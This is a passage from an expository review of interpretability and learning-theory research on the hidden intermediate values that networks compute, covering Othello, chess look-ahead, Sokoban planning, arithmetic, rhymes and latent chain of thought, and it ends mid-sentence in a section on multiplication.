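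More recent work has tested whether the board is just an artifact of probing. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and matched their representations of the squares to positions on the board without using labelled pairs. Accuracy reached 99% in some cases, which suggests that the probes did not impose the layout. Researchers also still use the original network, for example to study how rule violations appear in its activations (*From States to Dynamics*, 2026).

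### Chess moves that nobody has played yet

A chess network that receives the board as input doesn't have to reconstruct it, so the more interesting question is whether it computes future moves. Chess programs usually find good moves by trying out many continuations, and a network may do some of this internally.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents good moves up to two turns ahead. The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token, so the researchers could intervene on one square at a time. They chose puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves.

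In one test, researchers patched activations at individual squares. Patching the squares where later moves in the best line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. In another test, they set a single attention weight to zero, which cut the flow of information from one square to another. This had an outsized effect on the odds of the right move, even though each attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 such weights.

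In these puzzles, the first move is right partly because of the later move, so the later move is more like an exact intermediate than a proxy. But proving that a move is best also requires checking the opponent's other replies, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares different lines. They also don't know what algorithm produces the future moves. Cruz (2025) has since reported in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How it does so varies a lot between positions.

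The share of Leela's play that depends on looking ahead is unknown, because the puzzles were chosen to make it likely. Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee the right move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network seems to solve internally and then "forget", and argues that learned preferences override the look-ahead. To test this, it repeats Jenner and colleagues' interventions and measures the change in the right move's log-odds,

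$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This measure can detect look-ahead even when the move's probability is small. A fall from 2% to 0.2% counts as much as a fall from 50% to 9%.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network with 1.29 million weights on 10 × 10 puzzles. They rewarded it for placing boxes and solving puzzles, gave it a small penalty for each step, and didn't show it any plans to copy.

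The network's behavior already suggested some planning. When the network got six extra steps of computation at the start, while the player stood still, it solved an additional 4.7% of puzzles. The player also sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, despite the penalty. The six extra steps eliminated about 75% of these circles, so walking in circles may be a way to gain computing time.

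The network keeps a set of numbers for every square. Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from these whether a box would later leave the square and in which direction, using a method that Bush and colleagues developed at the same time. Other probes predicted the player's own path, the next box or the next target. To test a probe with direction p, they made the smallest change that raised its reading to a chosen level α:

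$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p).$$

| What the probe predicts | Probe's F1 score | New instruction followed | At least one of the alternatives followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| direction of each box | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| direction of the player | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

(The F1 score combines how many of a probe's detections are right with how many of the real cases it finds.)

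The next box can be read from the network about as well as the player's path, but changing either has little effect. Changing the plan for the boxes has a much larger effect. The average score for these changes is only 43.7%, partly because some of the changed plans would have made the puzzle unsolvable, and the network didn't follow those. The last column allows for this by counting a success if any alternative direction worked.

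The player's path still has some effect. In a level with two equally good routes for the player, editing this path on the first step was enough to determine which one the player took. The network seems to rely on the player's path mainly when the plan for the boxes doesn't determine the route.

A complete, valid plan is an exact intermediate because its first step is a correct move. But the network's plans can be wrong, and it keeps revising them. When Taufeeque and colleagues imposed a roundabout path in an almost empty level, the player followed it for the four steps of the intervention, then switched to a simpler path.

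### How the network builds the plan

The 2024 probes gave strong evidence for a plan but very little for a search among several plans. Taufeeque and colleagues still considered a search likely, mainly because extra computing time helped the network, but they couldn't rule out simpler rules of thumb. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied how the same network builds a plan and found that the probes were unnecessary. The network's state has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and many channels stand for a single direction. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. The earlier study had found similar channels for the player's next action, and these matched the action better than sparse autoencoder features did for all four directions.

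Suppose that a box is in column 2 of an empty row and its target is in column 6. The box has to move right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The network builds this plan from both ends:

1. Weights that respond to the image mark "right" at the box and just before the target, in columns 2 and 5.
2. Other weights extend the plan by one square at a time, forwards from the box to column 3 and backwards from the target to column 4, until the two halves meet.
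3. A wall puts a negative number in the channel. The same weights spread it back along the path, erasing a route that leads nowhere.
4. If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon became inactive, but both stayed active after they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other. Multiplying the plan-extending weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, which requires much longer plans than the network needed in training. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

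The network seems to choose whichever route connects first, rather than storing how long each route is. The first to connect is usually the shorter one, because plans grow by only a few squares at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the player take the longer of two routes.

The researchers assigned 59 channels to the plan and tested them by erasing what they had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute them from the current image. This lowered the share of solved puzzles by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The plan is clearly important, but 21 channels still have no known meaning.

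Direct edits to the box channels changed the player's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits using the old probe. For the player's own path, direct edits worked in 53.2% of cases and the old probe in 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The low scores in the 2024 study are therefore due partly to imprecise probes and partly to how little the network uses some of the values.

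### Shortest paths without a search

A network can also find a route without building it up square by square. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. The input lists the edges in random order, followed by a start node and a target node. The networks were 99.42% accurate on graphs of up to ten nodes that weren't in the training data. One-layer networks couldn't learn the task.

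After the first layer, the network that Cohen and colleagues studied seems to give each edge a position in space, so that edges close together in the graph are close together there too. They found no sign that it works outwards from the start and records the distance to each node, as standard path-finding methods do.

These positions resemble a known construction, the spectral embedding. It starts with the line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original graph and joins two of them if the edges share an endpoint. Let A be the matrix that has a 1 for each joined pair and 0 elsewhere, and let D be the diagonal matrix that counts each node's connections. The normalized Laplacian is

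$$\bar L = D^{-1/2}(D-A)D^{-1/2}.$$

Each edge's coordinates come from the eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues. In a ring of six nodes, the first two coordinates space the six edges evenly around a circle.

To find the next node, Cohen and colleagues' algorithm compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the target and follows the one that comes closest. Suppose the route has to go from node 0 to node 2 in the ring:

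| Edge at node 0 | Distance to edge 1–2 | Distance to edge 2–3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | **1.00** | 1.73 |
| 0–5 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

With the circle's radius set to 1, edge 0–1 has the smallest distance, so the route correctly goes to node 1. The next step compares edge 1–2 with itself, which gives a distance of 0, and the route reaches node 2.

The distance between edges is a proxy, because edges that are close together in the embedding don't always lie on a shortest path. It is still a very good proxy, since the algorithm was right on 99.32% of the test set. It needed only one coordinate for about 80% of graphs. For the others, Cohen and colleagues increased the number of coordinates until the algorithm found the path, which seems a more generous test than fixing the number in advance.

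The evidence that the transformers use this method is only correlational, which makes it weaker than the evidence for the Othello and Sokoban networks. Distances between edges in the four-head network have a correlation of 0.92 with those in the spectral embedding. In the second layer, some attention heads focus on edges at the current node and others on edges at the target, as the algorithm requires. The similar accuracy of the two methods adds little evidence. Their error rates add up to only 1.26%, so both would be right on at least 98.7% of the test set even if they worked in unrelated ways.

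Cohen and colleagues made one successful prediction. A ten-node graph can have 45 edges, so they expected the method to need a residual stream of at least about 45 numbers. A network with 64 numbers learned the task and one with 32 didn't, although the smaller network succeeded when they limited the graphs to 25 edges. But any method that stores separate information about every edge might have the same limit. A more direct test would swap the first-layer positions of two edges and check whether the path changes as the algorithm implies.

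## What intermediate values do language models compute without writing them down?

In Othello and Sokoban, researchers can calculate the correct value of a suspected helper for every position. They can rarely do this for ordinary text, so much of the evidence about language models comes from a few closely studied prompts. Arithmetic is an exception, because the right answer and the effect of a swap are easy to predict.

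### Two routes to 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. They used a transcoder with 30 million features to build attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. To find out what a feature responds to, they recorded its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

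The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main paths. One works with rough sizes, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other works only with last digits and looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Neither path is enough by itself. Twenty possible sums end in 5, from 5 to 195, and an estimate of 92 that may be off by up to 4 leaves nine possible sums, from 88 to 96. Those nine all have different last digits, so only 95 fits both. The last digit and the rough size together determine the answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

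This account includes no carry, because a rough sum of the whole numbers already reflects that 6 and 9 make more than 10. A model that adds this way could be very accurate even if a test for a carry found none. This may explain the Llama-3.1 result, although nobody has shown that Llama-3.1 uses the same two paths as Claude.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the one, but the graph for its answer still contained the two paths. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about its helper computations, at least for arithmetic.

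The best evidence that Claude uses the last-digit feature comes from citations of the journal *Polymer*, which aren't written as sums. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active there when the model has to predict the year of volume 36. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

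Sometimes the sum is only a step towards the answer. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also feed into later features that lead to 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favor the route to 27. The evidence for this comes from the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues don't report an intervention.

The researchers chose these examples because the method worked on them. It gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the results show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

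### A bag of heuristics or a single code

Researchers disagree about how to describe arithmetic in language models. Nikankin and colleagues call it a "bag of heuristics". As Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) summarize it in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, a small share of the MLP neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer in a certain range, an answer with a certain remainder, or two equal inputs. Many such neurons together produce the right answer, without a single coherent algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead describe a geometric code for numbers, much like the circles that small networks learn for modular addition.

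The two accounts may both be right about single neurons. A wave that repeats every ten numbers always peaks at the same last digit, so a neuron that follows a wave peaking at 5 would look like a heuristic for "ends in 5". Claude's two paths also fit both accounts, since a rough size could come from a heuristic for a range or from a wave with a long period.

They differ on what coordinates the neurons. If a model stores a number as a set of angles, rotating each angle by the right amount should add 1 to the answer of any sum. If the model instead uses separate rules, we have much less reason to expect one edit to shift them all consistently.

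Naganna and colleagues tested whether the heuristic neurons depend on the notation. They gave three Llama-3 models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each operation and format, they used 100 correctly answered prompts to rank the neurons by their effect on the answer and another 100 to test them. In the largest model, they looked only at layers from 16 onwards and at the last token before the answer.

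The rankings for the three formats overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. The researchers then kept only the top-ranked neurons in these layers and set the rest to their average values. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the signal for the right answer, while multiplication and division needed more. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed the signal, but removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The model therefore uses the shared neurons in all three formats, though the researchers left the attention heads and earlier layers intact throughout, and these may do much of the computation.

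Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. They used up to 600 pairs of runs for each direction of transfer.

| Operation | Failures corrected |
|---|---|
| addition and subtraction | over 97% |
| multiplication | 80% to 85% |
| division, from word problems to symbols | about 90% |
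| random neurons, all operations | close to 0% |

They conclude that failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits for each format. This seems too strong, because both runs involve the same calculation. The successful run's neurons help produce the right answer, so copying them into the other run could supply that answer no matter where that run had gone wrong. The result does show that later layers can use these neurons in much the same way in each format.

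The shared neurons often play different roles in different formats. On average, only 30.6% of them had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, although the figure for addition was 53.9%. Of the labels that Naganna and colleagues gave to shared neurons for addition in symbols, 79% describe properties of the result, such as its digits or range, rather than the inputs. Many of these neurons may therefore help to assemble the answer rather than compute an intermediate value.

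### Texas, between Dallas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that it both works out that Dallas is in Texas and uses a learned connection between Dallas and Austin. Their attribution graph contains a path through features for Texas and a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

They then intervened on the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced answers that weren't capitals. They also suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned only Dallas.

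The last test is good evidence that the model uses the state it doesn't write down. If it relied only on a direct link between Dallas and Austin, swapping Texas for California shouldn't make it answer Sacramento. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't U.S. states, but some needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into this computation.

This experiment used a single sentence with a few variations. Shalev Merin made similar swaps in Qwen2.5-7B for many more cities, and they changed the capital in most pairs. The two studies make it likely that models often compute the middle fact, but neither measures how often models rely on it in ordinary use. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which such reasoning was brittle or open to shortcuts.

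A model may fail because the middle fact forms too late. Suppose that a model normally looks up capitals in layers 10 to 18, but doesn't work out that a little-known town is in Texas until layer 20. The layers that could have used "Texas" have already run, so the model may get the capital wrong even though a probe can read the right state. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) examines the limits of this kind of reasoning. Writing the state down would avoid the problem, because the model would receive "Texas" as a new token and process it from the first layer.

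Some unwritten values don't correspond to a single word. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that largely the same features were active in the middle of the model. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Other features encoded the language and helped select the final word.

To test this, they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. So the operation, its input and the output language are at least partly separate values inside the model. But the synonym features had to be set to six times their normal strength, which makes this weaker evidence about what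 the model does by itself.

### Models that reason in hidden vectors

A model can get around the depth limit without writing anything down by running several extra times before it answers and passing a vector to itself each time. Researchers call this latent chain of thought. In one version, Coconut, the model's final hidden state becomes its next input. Another version, CODI, trains a model both to write out its reasoning and to answer after a fixed number of hidden steps. It also trains the model's internal state just before the answer to be similar in both cases.

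The hope is that the hidden steps work like the written ones. Liang and Pan tested this in a small three-layer transformer trained with CODI, on a task where every intermediate value is known:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = (s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1) \bmod 50.$$

For the inputs 7, 9 and 4, the first step takes 7 to 14 (since 7 × 9 + 1 = 64), and the second takes 14 to the answer, 7 (since 14 × 4 + 1 = 57). The question is whether the model computes the 14 without writing it down.

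It does in two-step problems like this one. The intermediate value was readable at all six hidden steps. To test whether the model used it, Liang and Pan changed the second input, which usually made the answer wrong, and then restored the original activations at a single position. Restoring them at the marker just before the hidden steps brought accuracy back to 100%. Accuracy recovered to about 80% when they restored the first hidden step and about 70% for the second, but it did not recover for later steps. Swapping in the state from a problem with the same last input but a different intermediate value also changed the answer, mainly at the same early positions.

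The third and fourth hidden steps can supply the value too. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from reading the hidden steps and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%, but access to any one of the first four hidden steps recovered most of the loss. Restoring only the third or fourth step may fail because the answer position still reads the wrong value from the earlier ones.

The last input takes a separate route. In the example, the 4 goes almost directly to the answer position, where the model combines it with the 14.

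In three-step problems, both intermediate values were readable, but in problems with four to 31 steps, only the last one or two were. Adding hidden steps or using a larger model didn't change this for the longest problems. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and no intermediate value was readable in the longer problems.

Liang and Pan explain the difference by how much information each step loses. Multiplying by 20 modulo 50 can give only five different results, so most of the information about the previous value is gone. With inputs from 1 to 49, 59% of multiplications lose some information. If the modulus is prime, multiplying by a number other than 0 never loses any, so the model has to keep track of the whole history. They found the same pattern in a second task, where they could directly set how many steps lose information.

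This explains the longest problems better than the shorter ones. The first input no longer affects the answer once the product of all the later inputs is a multiple of 50, which happens in almost 99% of 31-step problems but only about 18% of four-step problems. A model that reliably solves four-step problems must therefore use the first input in most of them, even though the early intermediate values aren't readable. It might store those values in a form that the probes miss, or combine several inputs at once.

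Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied larger models and more natural questions. They used Coconut and CODI versions of three language models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and set each of the six hidden steps to zero, one at a time. On grade-school math problems, in several models, this changed 10% to 20% of answers or more. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The effect varied by step and was smaller in stronger models.

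So the hidden steps affect the answers, but this doesn't show what they contain. Some answers may also have changed only because the all-zero state is unnatural. Li and colleagues, unlike Liang and Pan, had no list of correct intermediate values to look for.

They also measured how changing one step affects the model's answer distribution at later steps. When a model writes out its reasoning, each step mostly influences the next one. In the hidden versions, influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut early steps tended to influence the last one directly. Six hidden vectors are therefore not necessarily six reasoning steps, and researchers who label the third vector "step three" may be mislabeling it.

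Li and colleagues also tested the model on yes-or-no questions that it answered differently on different attempts. When they scored the two possible answers in the usual answer format, the model seemed to favor one from early on. When they read the same hidden states a different way, they found substantial support for both answers until the last step. So whether a model has "decided" at a given step depends partly on the method used to read its hidden states.

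### Counting characters to break a line

Researchers might overlook some useful intermediate values because they are so mundane. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that predicts such text has to compute when the next word won't fit. The model receives tokens rather than characters, and the input doesn't include the width.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that, by the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. If L is the line width, c the number of characters so far and w the length of the next word, including its space and any punctuation, the model should break the line when

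$$w > L - c.$$

In one prompt, the lines are about 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word is "aluminum", followed by a period. The word and its punctuation and spacing need ten characters, but only about eight remain, so the model starts a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues found all of these quantities inside the model. A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, although the average activations for the 150 possible counts form a curve that twists through about six dimensions rather than lying along a single direction. The curve keeps nearby counts distinguishable without very large activations for long lines.

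Two interventions show that the model uses the count. Removing these dimensions greatly worsened the model's predictions where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. In the aluminum prompt, the researchers replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Altering only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

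The count starts as a rough estimate. Attention heads in the first layer in effect multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by about four, the average length of a token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and using 11 heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

Other heads compare the count with the line width. Each is most active when a certain number of characters remain, but a single head can give almost the same output for 5 remaining characters as for 17. Several heads that are most active at different numbers resolve the ambiguity, much as several frequencies do in modular addition. Finally, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the predicted next word.

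Gurnee and colleagues first looked for this mechanism using only probes and patching, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained the probes to read quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Features from an automatically learned dictionary pointed them to the right quantities. Guessing a helper in advance can fail in this way even when a task's solution seems obvious.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tracks the same helper through training in a small transformer that learns to break lines at a single fixed width. Early in training, removing the dimensions for the character count has no effect. As the curve takes shape, removing them does more and more damage, and at about the same time the model begins to predict line breaks accurately.

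### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent possible rhymes for a couplet before it starts writing the second line. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The second line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise the second line and look for a rhyming word only at the end.

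At the line break, the researchers suppressed the features for these two words and activated a feature for "green", which made the model more likely to end the line in "green". The same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it, so it is more than a prediction of what will come. The "rabbit" features promote "like", which prepares for a comparison with a rabbit. Suppressing these features led the model to replace "like" with a word that suited "habit".

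In a larger test, Lindsey and colleagues activated the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and report that the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. One of the successes they list ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit", so the feature may represent the animal more than the exact word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word.

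Other models may behave differently. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects of later interventions on planned rhymes depended on the model and on where the researchers intervened.

### What will happen next in the story

Jung and colleagues asked whether models contain information about events much later in a story, not only about a rhyme one line ahead. They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each write 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model then marked 23,355 important events and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the outside world. An event could have more than one label. In a check on 30 stories, at least two of three human readers accepted 92% of the marked events.

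The researchers used linear probes at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events that the model hadn't started to write. In all four models, the probes could predict the labels of at least the next four events. In Gemma 4, they could predict up to nine events ahead, though few stories were long enough to test this.

The story so far also limits what can plausibly happen next, so a probe might only be picking up what any careful reader could infer. To check this, Jung and colleagues trained similar predictors on embeddings of the text, which are vectors that a separate model produces to summarize it. The table compares the results for the next event by average precision, where 1 is perfect and a constant guess scores about the fraction of examples that have the label.

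| Model | Constant guess | Better of the two main text predictors | Probe on the model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Much of what the probes can predict about the next event can therefore also be predicted from the text. For events further ahead, the activations had no significant advantage over both text predictors in any model. Being able to predict an event four steps ahead isn't good evidence of a long-range plan, though the models may still have one.

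Jung and colleagues also tested whether they could use a probe's direction to change the story. In OLMo, they added the direction for "the next event will change a relationship" at every token, in 100 stories per condition. At the second-highest strength, the average share of events that changed a relationship rose by 17 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered it by 24. Doubling the strength increased both effects but also made some stories repetitive or left them with no events.

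The same method failed in a pilot with Gemma 4. Pushing in either direction reduced the share of these events at high strengths, and many stories became incoherent. Yet the probe for the next event had worked better on Gemma than on OLMo.

Even the OLMo result doesn't show that the model normally uses this information to plan. The researchers intervened throughout the story, which could make the model write more about relationships without changing any plan for the next event. For the rhymes, the intervention worked only at the line break, and it also changed the words leading up to the ending. A comparable test for stories would change the state once, at the end of an event, and check whether the model prepares for a different next event.

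## Why does training find some helpers and miss others?

Claude learned to count the characters in a line without being asked to, but other helpers never develop, even on tasks where they would be very useful. One explanation is that each training step changes the weights in a direction that lowers the loss, so a helper is likely to develop if computing it lowers the loss before the rest of the solution exists. If the helper is useful only together with other parts that the network also lacks, training gets much less signal to develop it.

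### Two targets with the same inputs

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, make this precise with two targets. There are d inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Only three of them matter, and the network has to find out which:

$$T_1 = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, \qquad T_2 = x_1x_2x_3.$$

Both targets require the product of all three inputs, and x₁x₂ is an exact intermediate for that product. But the best possible mean squared error at each stage is very different:

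| What the network can compute | Error on T₁ | Error on T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 1 |
| x₁ | 2 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ | 0 | 0 |

For T₂, knowing x₁ and x₂ but not x₃ doesn't help predict the product, which is still equally likely to be 1 or −1. No single input or pair of inputs correlates with the target.

The same difference appears in the gradient. Take a neuron that outputs σ(w · x), where σ is a smooth function and the weights w start at around 1/√d. While the network's output is still close to zero, T₂ pushes the weight w₃ by an amount proportional to

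$$\mathbb{E}\big[x_1x_2\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\big] \approx w_1w_2\,\sigma'''(0),$$

which is only about 1/d. For T₁, the term x₁ pushes w₁ by about σ′(0), however many inputs there are. Once w₁ has grown, the term x₁x₂ pushes w₂ in proportion to w₁, and x₁x₂x₃ then pushes w₃ in proportion to w₁w₂. Each term makes the next one easier to find.

Detecting a push of size 1/d among the random variation between examples takes about d² examples. With d = 100 inputs, T₁ therefore needs about 100 examples and T₂ about 10,000, ignoring constants. A linear method can only reweight features chosen in advance, so it doesn't benefit from the easier terms and needs on the order of d³ examples for either target.

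### Staircases and leaps

Any function of inputs that are 1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) say that a function has this property if every product of two or more inputs in the sum has an input that can be removed to leave another product in the sum, and if the weights stay within fixed limits. They trained a five-layer network on 30 inputs, and it learned the sum of x₁, x₁x₂ and so on up to x₁⋯x₁₀ almost perfectly, learning the shorter products first. The same network learned nothing when the target was x₁⋯x₁₀ alone.

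The looser 2022 version, called the merged-staircase property, requires only that a function's products can be put in an order where each adds at most one new input. Abbe and colleagues proved that very wide two-layer networks can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to d only if it has this property. The property is also sufficient, except for certain special choices of the products' weights.

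By this definition, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ is easy to learn, although its first four terms only reveal which inputs matter and do none of the multiplication. The theory is therefore mainly about how hard it is to find the right inputs, and it treats computing with them as easy. That is reasonable when only a few inputs matter, but a long product may still be hard after the network has found all its inputs.

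Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend the theory to functions that don't form a staircase. If S₁, …, Sₘ are the sets of inputs in the function's products, its leap is

$$\mathrm{Leap} = \min_{\text{orders}}\ \max_i\ \big|\,S_i \setminus (S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\,\big|.$$

In words, put the products in the most favorable order and find the largest number of new inputs that any of them adds. So x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 2, because the second product adds two inputs at once. For a leap of L, the number of training steps grows as

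$$d^{\max(L-1,\,1)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Each step uses one new example and has to adjust weights for all d inputs, which makes the total computing time grow as d to the power max(L, 2).

Adding easier terms to a target can therefore make it far cheaper to learn:

| Target | Leap | Steps | With 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁⋯x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁⋯x₆ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
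| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁⋯x₆ | 1 | d | 100 |

This scaling is a conjecture for fully connected networks that start from random weights with no preferred direction, and for targets that depend on a small, fixed number of inputs. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for certain functions of normally distributed inputs. Their proof applies to two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with limits on the size of the weights. Ordinary training behaved similarly in a simulation with 100 inputs and products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, where the error fell in four sudden drops separated by long plateaus.

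None of this covers transformers trained on text. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list targets that depend on a few input directions as one of the solvable settings that give intuition about realistic networks. They also say the field still has no unified framework to explain why deep learning works.

### Progress that the loss doesn't show

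Networks can still learn a target that has no easy first step. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on sparse parity, where the answer is the product of a few inputs and the network has to find which ones. They tried 15 network designs with up to 30 inputs, of which up to four mattered. With a suitable learning rate, every design solved every version within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs.

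The loss typically stayed flat for most of training and then dropped suddenly. Although this resembles a random search that eventually succeeds, none of a million runs on one small problem succeeded almost immediately, as some would have with random search.

The gradient explains why training finds some helpers and misses others. Suppose a neuron has five inputs, each 1 or −1, and the target is x₁x₂. Its weights all start at 1, and it outputs the sum of its inputs, or 0 if the sum is negative. Training adjusts the weights to increase the correlation between this output and the target. Averaged over all 32 input combinations, the first step raises the weights of x₁ and x₂ by 0.1875 each and lowers the other three by 0.0625 each, with both amounts multiplied by the learning rate. This happens even though the neuron can't compute x₁x₂ and neither x₁ nor x₂ alone correlates with the target.

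Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. As problems get larger, the gap shrinks as n^(−(k − 1)/2), so detecting it takes about n^(k − 1) examples. They also measured how far any weight had moved since the start of training, and found that this distance grew steadily while the loss was still flat.

The proof for standard two-layer networks requires all weights to start at 1 or −1 and each training step to use enough examples to reveal the relevant inputs in a single step. The experiments worked with as few as one example per step, which the proof doesn't cover. As n grew, the number of steps needed began to rise faster than the results for small n had suggested.

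A flat loss is therefore weak evidence that no helper is developing, whether the target is a sparse parity or the Möbius sign that Lowry-Duda's networks never learned. In another experiment by Barak and colleagues, a deep network learned parity almost perfectly when all its layers trained together, but did no better than guessing when they trained one after another. So a layer can learn something useful even if it couldn't have lowered the loss by itself.

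### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Ordinary training can miss the helpers for multiplication, even though they are obvious. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. They wrote all numbers with the lowest digit first so that the network could produce the answer's digits in the order people calculate them.

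After ordinary training, the network got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of whole answers. Training for longer or using 12 layers didn't help.

The same two-layer network reached 100% with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, each training example includes written steps between the question and the answer. After every pass through the data, the researchers delete the first eight remaining tokens of these steps, until none are left. The finished network receives only the question and writes only the answer, like the network that failed.

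The helper that Bai and colleagues looked for is the running sum. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. The running sum for column k of the answer is

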